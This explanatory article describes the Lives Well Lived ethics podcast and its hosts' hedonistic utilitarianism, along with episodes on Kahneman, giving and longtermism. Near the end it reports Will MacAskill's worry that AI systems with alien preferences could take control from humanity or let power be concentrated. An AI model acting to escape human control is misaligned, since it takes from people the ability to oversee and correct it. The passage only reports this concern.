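# Lives Well Lived: Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek's Ethics Podcast

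## The podcast, its hosts and its place among effective altruism media

*Lives Well Lived* is an interview podcast about ethics and happiness, hosted by the philosophers Peter Singer, an Australian who taught for many years at Princeton University, and Katarzyna (Kasia) de Lazari-Radek, of the University of Łódź in Poland. They started it in spring 2024 and have since interviewed psychologists, novelists, animal activists, charity founders, musicians and one AI system. In *‘Lives Well Lived’ Podcast*, Singer describes the guests as people who have lived well in two senses, because they lead ethical lives and feel fulfilled and happy with what they have achieved. Someone can live well in one sense but not the other. A person who gives away a large share of their income, or a kidney, might be happier for it or might be worse off, and the hosts ask people who have done such things to find out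 which.

### Two utilitarians

Singer works mostly in practical ethics and is best known, by his own account, for *Animal Liberation* and for writing about global poverty. His writing on poverty begins with "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay about refugees who had fled to India from the war in East Bengal (now Bangladesh). Singer argues that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. People in rich countries can do that by giving to relief agencies, so they ought to give. In his famous illustration, anyone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy.

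Most of the dispute is about whether the duty to save a child drowning in a pond extends to people in need in Bengal. Singer holds that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help weakens the duty. Many philosophers accept the duty to save the child but resist the broader principle because, read strictly, it requires people to keep giving until another dollar would hurt them as much as it helps the recipient. *The Life You Can Save* (2009), the popular book that grew out of the essay, asks for much less in practice, about 5 per cent of income from people who are comfortably off and more from the rich. Singer also co-founded a charity of the same name, which recommends organisations to give to.

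In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. Much of the book documents what happens to animals in factory farms and laboratories. His test for having interests is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog has interests because it can feel pain, while a stone feels nothing and so cannot be wronged.

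De Lazari-Radek is an associate professor at Łódź, as the University of Lodz notes in *Jak żyć dobrze i etycznie. Drugi sezon „Lives Well Lived” dostępny!*. She and Singer wrote together long before they hosted the podcast. Project Syndicate's *Peter Singer*, a contributor's biography, credits them with two joint books, *The Point of View of the Universe* and *Utilitarianism: A Very Short Introduction*. The first, from 2014, defends the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that the good of any one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. It troubled Sidgwick that putting one's own good first seemed just as rational, and he found no argument that settled the matter.

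The two hosts think evolution helps to settle whether it is rational to put one's own good first. Natural selection would have made people favour themselves and their kin whether or not doing so is rational, so the strong feeling that one's own good comes first is poor evidence that it does. Selection would not be expected to produce equal concern for strangers, so the same explanation does not discredit that concern. An obvious worry is that the argument would also discredit the belief that pain is bad, which evolution can explain too and which utilitarians need to keep.

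The hosts defend both utilitarianism and hedonism. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for the wellbeing of everyone affected, counted equally. A town that can afford either a fountain or a clinic should build whichever does more for its people's wellbeing, and the mayor's wellbeing gets no extra weight. Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in pleasant rather than painful experience, so a prize that never brings its winner any enjoyment has added nothing to the winner's life. Singer came to hedonism late, having earlier measured wellbeing by how far people get what they prefer. In the notes to the podcast's first episode, the hosts hope that, "being hedonists", they will give their listeners pleasure.

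Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that owes a lot to Singer's 1972 essay. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. For example, someone with $1,000 to give would compare what several charities achieve with that amount before choosing one. Part of the movement has adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might put money into preventing a pandemic that could end humanity, mainly for the sake of the generations who would otherwise never live. The hosts interviewed Will MacAskill, a founder of the movement, in March 2026, and Singer's *New Podcast Release* lists the moral importance of future generations among the subjects.

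### Ninety-seven entries

The podcast launched as Singer was retiring. Radioinfo's *Peter Singer and Kasia de Lazari-Radek explore Lives Well Lived* (2024) reported that he was about to leave Princeton and was moving his philosophy discussions from the classroom to the podcast. A 56-second trailer came out on 29 April 2024. In the first full episode, released on 16 May, the hosts talked to each other for 38 minutes about what they think a good life is. The next episode, released a week later, featured the first guest, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in his last public interview.

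These dates come from My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes de Lives Well Lived*, a catalogue that reproduces the producers' show notes for each episode. The first season ended on 3 October 2024 with the novelist Joyce Carol Oates. According to the notes, Oates challenged the podcast's core themes and cared more about literary output than about emotional introspection. The hosts spent the second half of the episode discussing what their guests so far had in common.

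The psychologist Steven Pinker opened the second season in January 2025. The third season was under way by September of that year, and the producers' page for *STEPHEN FRY and the defining moment that almost destroyed his future* lists it as the season's second episode. That season had at least 21 entries and ended with a series of re-releases over the winter holidays. The fourth season began on 5 February 2026 with the journalist Jennifer Wallace and was still running at the end of November.

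In early June 2026, the Apple Podcasts page for Singer and de Lazari-Radek's *Lives Well Lived* (2024) listed 83 episodes. Eleven more came out by 29 October, for a total of 94, and the analytics service Pod Engine counted the same number up to that date. The podcast directory moon.fm lists three more entries for November, which brings the total to 97. That total includes the trailer and at least seven re-releases, so at most 89 episodes are original.

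The podcast's autumn guests came from a range of fields. On 1 October the hosts spoke to Elaine Perlman and Joshua Morrison, who each gave a kidney to a stranger. Ben Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, discussed work in the age of AI on 15 October, and Lynda Gratton discussed her book about careers in a hundred-year life on 29 October. Marianne Jauncey, the medical director of a supervised injecting centre in Sydney, appeared on 12 November. According to the episode notes, the centre has had more than 1.3 million injections and 12,500 overdoses without a death on site. On 19 November the hosts re-released their interview with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had just won the Berggruen Prize, and on 26 November they spoke to the writer and broadcaster David Edmonds. New episodes originally came out every Thursday but now come out every second Thursday. On that schedule,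 the next is due on 10 December.

### How an episode works

The podcast's premise, which the notes to the first episode attribute to Aristotle, is that we can learn what it is to live well by studying the lives of people who do. This is circular, since the hosts need some idea of a good life before they can decide whom to invite. It helps that their two criteria, ethics and fulfilment, are loose enough to admit guests who disagree with them. The Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, for example, told the hosts, who are both hedonists, that true happiness comes from altruism and compassion, not from the endless pursuit of personal pleasure.

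Episodes usually have two hosts and one guest, though a few have two or three guests. Most run between 40 and 80 minutes; the longest of the first season, with the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris, lasts almost 94. The interviews have become shorter, with listed running times averaging about 70 minutes for the 20 in the first season and about 55 for the 22 new episodes from February to November 2026. At the launch, radioinfo reported that every guest would be asked at the end whether they think they have lived well.

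Rachel Barrett has produced the show from the beginning. Suzi Jamil's role is less clear. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025), an article about a chatbot that imitates Singer, mentions that Jamil was "facilitating" both the podcast and Singer's newsletter as they started up, and the producers continued to thank her in the show notes into early 2026. Singer credits a media director with leading the podcast's development and promotion. Volunteers did research for the early seasons.

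From May 2024 to January 2025, the show notes included a request for support through Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. The podcast later had sponsors. According to the notes for MacAskill's March 2026 episode, people could "now" watch it on YouTube. Almost every new episode since May 2026 has had a video version.

Singer writes about new episodes in *Bold Reasoning*, his Substack newsletter, and these posts are the closest thing to a free transcript. *New Podcast Release: Zoe Weil* is an "edited and condensed version" of the conversation, arranged under thematic headings, so its quotations may be tidier than what the guest said and may appear in a different order. The extracts do preserve the manner of the interviews. Weil, who trains teachers in what she calls humane education, says that for people who care about the world's problems, the only way through despair is to act.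 Singer replies that they could also "ignore the problems and have fun," then asks whether some causes are better than others. Weil has her own priorities but does not think it is her place to tell other people what to work on. Her answer is far from effective altruism, and Singer tries once more before the conversation moves on.

According to Singer's website, the podcast had more than 300,000 downloads by August 2025, but no independent figure is public. Singer also reports that donors behind over 40 per cent of gifts to The Life You Can Save in 2024 named him as an influence, but he has been a public figure for fifty years, and nobody has measured how much of that influence came from the podcast. Pod Engine lists average ratings of 4.8 out of 5 from 57 people on Apple Podcasts in the United States and 5.0 from 161 on Spotify. Fans leave most ratings, so these averages are weak evidence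 of what other listeners think.

### Beside the 80,000 Hours Podcast and Clearer Thinking

The best-known podcast to come out of effective altruism is produced by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The show is meant to help listeners understand the world's most pressing problems well enough to work on them, so the guests are mostly specialists and the conversations are very long. *Beyond human minds* (2025), a compilation on consciousness in animals and machines, runs to more than three and a half hours. Its host, Luisa Rodriguez, says that the team decided against cutting it further and that a session of four hours and forty minutes with the philosopher David Chalmers was among the show's most popular. The full text is free online with time stamps.

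*Lives Well Lived* has covered some of the same subjects in much shorter episodes. Podbay lists a 43-minute episode from April 2026 with Derek Shiller, who studies AI consciousness. Todd, who has also given 80,000 Hours an interview with a transcript, appeared in a 50-minute episode in October. An hour gives guests time to state a view and say something about how they came to it, but it is rarely long enough for the hosts to examine an argument in detail. Without a full transcript, readers cannot easily check how the hosts used the time. Pod Engine has transcripts of 31 of the 94 episodes it counted, but only paying subscribers can read them in full.

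Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg's "podcast about ideas that matter", is somewhere in between. Greenberg asks each guest to bring four or five ideas, discusses them for usually about an hour, and puts a transcript on the episode's page. Kahneman, Morrison and the happiness researcher Michael Plant have been on both Clearer Thinking and Lives Well Lived. Greenberg also interviewed an AI system, GPT-3, years before Singer and de Lazari-Radek spoke to Anthropic's Claude. Singer has been a guest on both Clearer Thinking and the 80,000 Hours podcast.

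The three podcasts differ mainly in what the hosts look for in a guest. Greenberg looks for ideas, and the hosts of 80,000 Hours look for expertise that listeners can use. Singer and de Lazari-Radek are interested in the guest's life, so they can invite people like the songwriter Paul Simon, who would be an odd choice for an interview about global priorities. This focus also makes their podcast the easiest of the three for someone who has never heard of effective altruism.

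### Ties to effective altruism organisations

The podcast belongs to its two hosts, and no EA organisation publishes it, but it has clear connections to EA. The notes for the June 2024 episode with the historian Yuval Noah Harari direct listeners to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on animal welfare, global poverty and AI, but don't explain its connection to Harari. Shiller, the guest in April 2026, works there.

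The podcast has given more attention to The Life You Can Save. Its co-founder Charlie Bresler was the guest on 19 December 2024, in the season when people give most. According to the episode notes, the organisation has raised over $100 million to fight extreme poverty. The notes also include suggestions to donate to Development Media International and Unlimit Health, which fights parasitic disease. Two months later, the notes to an interview with Safeena Husain directed listeners to The Life You Can Save to support her charity, Educate Girls. Singer is recommending an organisation he helped to found, but the notes to Bresler's episode mention this, so listeners can take it into account.

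More recently, GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, sponsored four consecutive episodes in December 2025. According to the episode notes on Audible, listeners could have a donation matched up to $100 and were asked to enter the podcast's name at checkout.

On 17 September 2026, *Lives Well Lived* thanked "this week's sponsor: CEA career bootcamp" in its Acast notes for Dana Suskind's episode on raising children. CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford-based charity that supports the movement worldwide. On its page *Make your high-impact career pivot*, CEA describes the bootcamp as a free four-day online course, with sessions in October, and says that people who knew little about effective altruism beforehand have tended to gain more from it.

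A job advertisement, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Career Bootcamp Lead*, explains why the charity would pay for a place on this programme. The course had 137 graduates in its first year, and the charity wants to more than double that number in 2026 by testing advertising and sponsorship that reach experienced professionals outside the EA community. The podcast is a sensible place to find them because some of its listeners may have come to hear Stephen Fry. There is little sign that the money has changed the guest list. Of the 22 new episodes between February and November 2026, only those with MacAskill, Shiller and Todd feature people from the movement's central organisations.

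## What the hosts and guests mean by living well

The hosts close by asking whether a guest has lived well, which is hard to answer without some idea of what that means. Four ideas come up repeatedly on the podcast: pleasant experience, life satisfaction, meaning and mattering.

### Four answers

The hosts' own answer, as hedonists, is pleasant experience.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, which surveys usually record as a score from 0 to 10. The World Happiness Report, which the economists Richard Layard and John Helliwell edit with several colleagues, ranks countries by such a score. Layard talked to the hosts about life satisfaction and government policy in February 2025, according to the show notes in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Lives Well Lived*. Six weeks later Michael Plant, founding director of the Happier Lives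 Institute, discussed that year's report and some effective charities. A government can use the score without believing that wellbeing consists of it, because it may be the cheapest way to find out how millions of people are doing.

Meaning is the sense that one's life has a purpose and makes a difference. Arthur Brooks, a social scientist who appeared on the podcast in April 2025, describes it in his books as one of three parts of happiness, along with enjoyment and satisfaction. By satisfaction he means the reward of achieving something after working for it, not a survey score.

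Mattering is the sense that other people value you and that you have something of value to give. The journalist Jennifer Wallace distinguished it from self-esteem in her February 2026 episode, according to Acast. Someone can think highly of herself and still suspect that nobody would miss her. Two weeks later the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein discussed a broader need to feel that one's life matters, which people try to meet through relationships, achievements, fame or moral purpose. Meaning and mattering overlap, and some psychologists don't separate them. On the University of Chicago's podcast Big Brains, Shigehiro Oishi said that people with meaningful lives feel that they make a difference and that they matter to others.

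An invented example shows how a life can go well by one of the four standards and badly by another. Ewa has spent thirty years alone, compiling a dictionary of a dying language. Most of the work is tedious and her back hurts, so by the hosts' standard her life is going badly. She has no doubt that the dictionary is worth making, so her life has plenty of meaning. She scores her life 5 out of 10, because she had planned to finish by fifty and is now sixty. She hardly matters to anyone, and her publisher has stopped answering her letters. Then a village school starts using the unfinished dictionary, and the teachers write to thank her. Now she matters, but her days are as tedious as before, apart from a few happy mornings when the post arrives. A hedonist friend would buy Ewa a better chair or talk her into an easier job, while a friend who cared more about mattering would introduce her to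 the teachers.

### The hosts' argument for hedonism

The hosts take their argument from Henry Sidgwick and set it out in their 2014 book. It works mostly by elimination:

1. Ethics tells us to promote the good of everyone impartially, but this leaves open what the good is.
2. What is good for someone depends either on what that person wants or on something else, such as knowledge or excellence, that is good for people whether they want it or not.
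3. Getting what one wants is not what makes a life go well.
4. Knowledge, excellence and the like are not good in themselves either.
5. On reflection, only conscious experiences are good or bad in themselves.
6. An experience is good in itself when it is desirable simply as a feeling, and such feelings are what we call pleasure.

In a standard example against desire theories, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes she recovers. She does, but he never hears of it. He has got what he wanted, but his life seems no better for it. Lists of objective goods have a different problem. They may include things a person cares nothing about, and the hosts think that whatever is good for someone must resonate with something that person desires or values. According to *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*, Sidgwick's hedonism combines elements of both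 approaches.

The hosts argue for hedonism by elimination, so the strength of their argument depends on their case against each rival theory. They word their conclusion carefully. A review of *The Point of View of the Universe* quotes them as finding hedonism "the most plausible alternative" if no desire theory is satisfactory. The reviewer thinks their objections rule out any satisfactory desire theory.

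The hosts are less sure about what pleasure is. In *Doing Our Best For Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, their 2016 reply to their critics, they consider the idea that pleasure is a "hedonic gloss" that the brain adds to various sensations. If the gloss is one particular kind of feeling, as sweetness is one kind of taste, they have to explain why that feeling alone has value, even for someone who doesn't want it. If pleasure is instead whatever feeling we want for its own sake, the theory depends on desire again. They say these problems need more work. They are also unsure how to answer evidence that the brain handles pleasure and pain quite differently, which would make it harder to subtract one from the other.

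Another old complaint is that hedonism is a philosophy for pigs. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, and the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If pleasures simply add up, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this sort of result by ranking intellectual pleasures above bodily ones. De Lazari-Radek (2016), in *O dwóch zarzutach przeciw hedonizmowi* ("On two arguments against hedonism"), follows Sidgwick in rejecting Mill's solution, because anyone who prefers a nobler pleasure to a greater one is valuing something other than pleasure. She suggests that the oyster's life repels us because we picture ourselves living it, and what pleases an oyster would not please us. That may explain the reaction, but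 a long enough oyster life would still contain more pleasure than Haydn's.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to their brain, would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not remember plugging in. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life. *Experience Machine* (2016) explains that if hedonism is true, plugging in would be at least as good as any other life, because all that counts is how a life feels from the inside. Nozick thinks we would refuse, because we want to do things, to be a certain kind of person and to live in contact with reality.

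Most people do refuse to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants in a study by Dan Weijers were against it, as were 71 per cent of those given a shorter version of the story by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

De Lazari-Radek replies that these refusals may come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. In one experiment, students who had been given a mug wanted more than twice as much money for it as other students thought it was worth. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed Nozick's question and told people that they were already in the machine. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. So did 87 per cent of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and half of those told that they were really multimillionaires in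 Monaco.

De Brigard's version is also biased, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by changing the story and asking what a stranger should do, and 55 per cent of his students said the stranger should plug in. So the thought experiment doesn't refute hedonism as easily as Nozick thought. But a large minority still preferred reality for the stranger, and de Lazari-Radek accepts that De Brigard's participants were not simply choosing the most pleasure.

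Crisp, who defends hedonism, has a version that avoids both the bias and any worry about power cuts. One woman writes a fine novel, makes scientific discoveries and enjoys her life. Another spends her whole life in the machine and has exactly the same experiences. A hedonist has to say that the two women are equally well off. De Lazari-Radek accepts this and tries to explain why it sounds wrong by arguing that evolution made us pursue goals, so we admire the woman who achieved something even when we try to consider only her wellbeing. Perhaps her life is morally better, because she contributed to the world, without being better for her. This answer is consistent, though it will mainly persuade people who already doubt their intuitions about such cases.

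The machine is also a problem for the other three answers if they are about how life seems. De Lazari-Radek describes a woman whose friends think her a conceited fool but are kind enough to hide it until she dies. She feels valued, and might have scored her life 9 out of 10. Anyone who thinks she has missed something must hold that mattering involves actually being valued, not just feeling valued.

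### Daniel Kahneman's last interview

When the hosts interviewed Daniel Kahneman, they discussed the difference between a life that feels as if it matters and one that really does. Kahneman won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how people make decisions. He and Amos Tversky showed that people give more weight to losses than to equal gains, which helps to explain the status quo bias.

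Kahneman, who also studied happiness, distinguished the experiencing self, which feels whether something hurts now, from the remembering self, which judges how it was on the whole. The remembering self judges by the most intense moments and the end, and largely ignores how long anything lasted. First Things' *The Death of Daniel Kahneman* describes an experiment about Jen, a fictitious woman who is extremely happy until her sudden death. Doubling the length of her life made no difference to how desirable participants thought it was. Adding five years that were pleasant, but less happy than the rest, lowered their estimate of her total happiness. Kahneman thought this indefensible, and a hedonist must agree, since five pleasant years can only add to the total. In a 2018 interview, however, he said that people care more about being satisfied with the story of their lives than about being happy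 from moment to moment.

The hosts wrote to Kahneman on 19 March 2024 to suggest an interview in May. He replied that he would not be available, because he had decided to end his life later in March. He was 90 and in fairly good health. The hosts did not try to dissuade him, but asked him to treat the interview as a last chance to tell people what they should know about living well. He accepted, though he did not want to discuss his decision. They recorded the interview on 23 March, four days before he died, and found him cheerful and lively.

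Lives Well Lived released its episode *DANIEL KAHNEMAN* on 23 May. According to the episode notes, it covers Kahneman's research, the importance of collaboration and how he finds objective meaning. Listeners did not yet know how he had died. A blogger who learned this later found the conversation a little slow, almost as if the hosts would have preferred to talk about assisted suicide (*Danny Kahneman's last interview, and its backstory*, 2025).

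Towards the end, Kahneman surprised the hosts by denying that his work had any objective significance. Other people said it benefited humanity, but he got up in the morning because he liked the work. The hosts objected that some things are objectively good to do with your life. Kahneman answered that if there was an objective point of view, he was "totally irrelevant to it", given the size and complexity of the universe. He felt he had lived well, but added that this was only a feeling. As radioinfo reported, he was content with a life that was objectively meaningless but felt meaningful to him.

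By his own account, Kahneman enjoyed his work, was satisfied with what he had done and found his life meaningful. He and the hosts disagreed only about whether his life mattered objectively, and the hosts have the better argument. A headache hurts as much in a large universe as in a small one, so the size of the universe makes no difference to whether relieving it is worthwhile. Kahneman could still have said that nothing is objectively worth doing, but he would have needed a different argument.

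In April 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the circumstances of Kahneman's death, de Lazari-Radek and Singer published "There's a Lesson to Learn from Daniel Kahneman's Death" in *The New York Times*. The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted it as *If we are to live well, we need to be able to* (2025). The hosts ask why friends, family and the ability to work did not give him enough reason to go on living, and they believe it was because he denied objective significance. They conclude that people should be able to discuss, without shame or taboo, when a life is complete. If someone reflects carefully and remains firmly convinced for some time that their life is complete, they argue, that person is the best judge of what is good for them.

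The essay also considers objections to allowing assisted dying for people who are not terminally ill. Some people who say they are tired of life might feel differently after counselling, so the hosts would make it compulsory. Others might feel under pressure because they think they are a burden. The hosts reply with figures from Oregon, where 42 per cent of the terminally ill patients who had an assisted death in the previous year were concerned about being a burden and 89 per cent about losing autonomy. Because those patients were already dying, the figures are weak evidence of how much pressure healthy old people would feel if the law included them.

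The hosts' explanation of Kahneman's decision is a guess. In his letter, Kahneman gave a different reason. He wanted to avoid the decline of the last years of life, and First Things notes that his wife had died after years of dementia. The essay also fits awkwardly with hedonism. Kahneman wrote that he still enjoyed many things, and for a hedonist, whether more life would be good for someone depends on how it would feel. People can be wrong about that, as Kahneman spent much of his career showing. There may be good reasons to respect a person's choice anyway, but they can't depend on the claim that people know best what will make them happy.

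### Guests who resist the question

The producers later retitled the episode with Joyce Carol Oates, who put her books before introspection, to say that she "is not interested in a life well lived". Hedonists can answer with what philosophers call the paradox of hedonism, that people tend to get more pleasure by aiming at something else. De Lazari-Radek connects it with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's finding that people are happiest when absorbed in an activity. A writer who never thinks about her happiness may therefore be very happy. A writer whose novels made her miserable, but who was still glad to have written them, would be harder for hedonists to explain. They would have to say that she gave up some of her own good for her readers, or that she was mistaken.

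The hosts and the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard disagree less than they seem to. Ricard's claim that happiness comes from altruism is about what causes happiness. The hosts' hedonism is a view about what makes a life good, so someone could believe both. The hosts also follow Sidgwick in distinguishing egoists, who aim at their own happiness, from utilitarians, who aim at everyone's, and they don't recommend the pursuit of personal pleasure. They would disagree with Ricard if he thought compassion was worth having even when it made nobody feel better.

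### Whether ethical people are happier

The podcast's description presents its guests as both ethical and happy, which suggests that the two go together, but the hosts' philosophy doesn't guarantee that they do. Utilitarians count their own happiness as part of the total, and in *Doing Our Best For Hedonistic Utilitarianism* the hosts accept that someone who picks the sorbet she likes less has done something very slightly wrong. But her happiness is only one person's among billions, so she ought to give away half her income if doing so saves several lives and makes her a little sadder.

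The interviews can't show how often ethics and happiness conflict, because the hosts choose guests who seem to have both. If half the people in a town of 1,000 are ethical and half are happy, with no connection between the two, about 250 will be both. If a podcast invites only those 250, every ethical guest will be happy, even though ethical people in the town are no happier than anyone else. The interviews leave out people who gave too much and regretted it, or who burned out in their first year at a charity.

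Many guests are also famous or successful in their careers, which could make them happy however they treat other people. They also answer in public. Saying whether one has lived well relies on the remembering self, which judges life in retrospect, so someone could sincerely say yes after decades of mostly unpleasant days.

Interviews are better at showing what is possible. One happy person who has given away a great deal disproves the claim that such a life must be miserable. First-hand accounts can also correct outsiders' assumptions. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who talked to the hosts in May 2025 about living with disabilities, questions the conventional view of how disability affects wellbeing. People without disabilities are badly placed to judge this by imagining it. To find out whether ethical people are usually happier, researchers would need to survey people who wouldn't be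 invited onto a podcast. Layard and Plant work with surveys that include such people, but the surveys would also have to measure how ethically each person lives, and there is no agreed way to do that.

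## Doing good for others, for animals and for future people

The hosts think ethics requires a lot, which matters if ethics and happiness can conflict. In his 1972 essay, Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to keep giving until they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. He also offered a weaker version, which never requires people to give up anything morally significant but would still change how most comfortable people live. Under this version, a mother could keep the money she needs for her children's education, but not the money she spends on clothes she hardly wears.

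### Whether the argument demands too much

Rescuing one child from a pond takes very little sacrifice. But suppose there is another child in the pond every time you walk past. Each child matters as much as the first, and each rescue is as small a sacrifice, but together the rescues soon leave you without a job or free time. Many critics conclude that Singer's principle must be false, because morality can't require people to devote their whole lives to strangers.

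One reply is that people only have to do their fair share. Singer rejected this in 1972. If everyone who could afford it gave a little, that would be enough, but most people don't, and the remaining children still need help. He answers the objection mainly by separating what people ought to do from what it is useful to ask of them. Suppose a charity asks 1,000 people earning $60,000 for half their income. If five agree, it raises $150,000. If it asks for 5 per cent instead and 200 agree, it raises $600,000. The larger total is a good reason to ask for 5 per cent, but it doesn't show that people owe only 5 per cent.

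Charlie Bresler, a guest on the podcast in December 2024, came to charity late, after a career in business. Acast's notes to his episode mention the importance of feeling good about altruistic actions. His example suggests that giving doesn't have to feel like a loss, though a former millionaire can give away a lot and still be comfortable.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who appeared in May 2025, is more interested in people's talent than their money. He wants ambitious people to move into careers that tackle major problems, and he co-founded The School for Moral Ambition in 2024, as Sam Harris' *Better Things & Better People* (2025) notes. People who enjoy hard work may not find this much of a sacrifice. Both guests make a demanding life look more attractive, but critics who deny that anyone is obliged to live that way could admire them and still disagree with Singer.

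### Will MacAskill on giving and careers

Will MacAskill lives on much less than most guests. In extracts Singer published from their 19 March 2026 interview, MacAskill says that as a teenager he already believed people ought to give much more, but lacked the motivation to do it. Once he started volunteering, it troubled him that he wasn't acting on his values. Then he met people who lived on £9,000 a year and had pledged to give away everything above a baseline.

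He now lives on the equivalent of £20,000 a year, which he considers quite luxurious, and donates the rest. He has deliberately cultivated cheap interests, and he is most willing to spend money on saving time. Most of the time he doesn't feel he is sacrificing anything he really values. Living on the same budget would be much harder for someone supporting children or a sick parent.

A fixed baseline lets people know when they can stop, but by the strict version of Singer's principle, MacAskill stops too soon. If he lived as cheaply as the people who inspired him and donated the difference, he would probably save at least one more child a year at his own estimate of the cost, even allowing for inflation. When Singer asked whether he was living a good life, MacAskill said that he was living by his own values. He feels tension because he could always do more, but thinks it is important to maintain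 his "overall humanity".

MacAskill thinks people choosing a career should start with what the world needs and which aptitudes are scarce, then ask where they might fit in. A programmer who dreams of making games might instead work on software that detects disease outbreaks. She might also take a well-paid job at a bank and fund two other people to do that work, which effective altruists call earning to give. Her own preferences still matter, because she would have to like the job enough to do it well for years.

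### What $5,000 buys

MacAskill told the hosts that a highly effective organisation can do hundreds or even thousands of times as much good with a donation as an average one. He said a donor can save a child's life in a poor country for $5,000, or give someone in a rich country perhaps one more month. If the child lives another sixty years, that is 720 months of life rather than one. But this compares helping people in poor countries with helping people in rich ones, so someone who already gives to a decent malaria charity can't expect to do hundreds of times more good by switching to a better one.

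His figure agrees with current estimates. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives an average cost per life saved for each of four programmes it funded from 2022 to 2024. A donor who earns $60,000 a year and gives a tenth of it for thirty years would give $180,000, enough to save 36 children at $5,000 per life. The table shows what she would achieve at GiveWell's estimates.

| Programme | Unit cost | Cost per life saved | Lives saved with $180,000 |
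|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | 51 |
| Malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | 45 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per infant | $4,500 | 40 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | 33 |

For $5,500 she can buy about 900 nets. Most of the children who sleep under them would have lived anyway, so she will never know which ones she saved.

GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) explains such an estimate using malaria medicine in Nigeria, which saves a life for about $3,000. A child needs 4.4 monthly treatments on average, at $1.37 each, so $3,000 protects about 500 children for a season. About 70 per cent of malaria deaths happen in that season, and the medicine reduces deaths by 46 per cent. If malaria would otherwise kill six in every 1,000 children in a year, about four would die during the season and the medicine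 would save two of them, or one for every 500 children treated. GiveWell also adjusts for what other funders might have paid for. If malaria would have killed only three in 1,000, the cost per life would double, so $5,000 is a rough estimate.

### Future generations and AI

Singer asked MacAskill how he balances present problems against future ones. MacAskill replied that the present has enough problems and people should be working on them, but that some risks could end civilisation or kill everyone, which would be extremely bad because there would be no future.

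The argument for putting such risks first depends on very large numbers. At $5,000 per life, $1 million spent on bed nets saves 200 children. Suppose that spending the money on pandemic prevention would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, and that extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives. On average that saves 10,000 lives, fifty times as many. If the reduction is only one in ten billion, the average falls to ten lives, and nets would be the better choice. Nobody can measure which figure is closer. The calculation also treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a child's death, which many people don't accept.

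MacAskill has become more and more worried about AI. He thinks it is more likely than not that AI will bring enormous change within five or ten years, and that it will automate research and development, with AI scientists eventually replacing human ones entirely. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he was already taking seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

The episode's title refers to an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of technical progress once AI can do research and development. Human researchers take decades to train and have to sleep, whereas a company could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher day and night. Those copies could design better systems, which could then design the next ones. Progress might speed up by less than the increase in researchers, because running experiments and building chip factories would still take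 time.

MacAskill told the hosts about two dangers from AI. One is that humanity might lose control to AI systems with "quite alien preferences". The other, which worries him most, is that power might become extremely concentrated once AI can generally substitute for people. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and tax collectors, who can refuse to obey. If machines did all those jobs, a dictator could rule without people's cooperation.

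If MacAskill is right about the timing, most people alive today would live through these changes, so even someone who doesn't care about the year 3000 would have good reason to worry about them.

### Singer's doubts about longtermism

Singer accepts that suffering matters just as much whenever it happens, but he has doubts about what follows in practice. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warned that viewing everything in terms of extinction can make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He pointed out that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of the future to justify their crimes, although he did not suggest that any longtermist would accept atrocities. He recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also benefit people now. He argued that helping people escape poverty and get an education was as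 likely to move things in the right direction as almost anything else.

Readers who replied on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, thought fighting poverty was very unlikely to reduce the risk of extinction as much as direct work on that risk, such as AI safety research. Singer's essay gives no evidence to the contrary. Another reader noted that fanatics could misuse concern for billions of farmed animals in the same way, but that possibility would almost certainly not have persuaded Singer to abandon *Animal Liberation*. Neither objection undermines his practical advice, and some work on AI could meet his condition if the risks are as close as MacAskill thinks.

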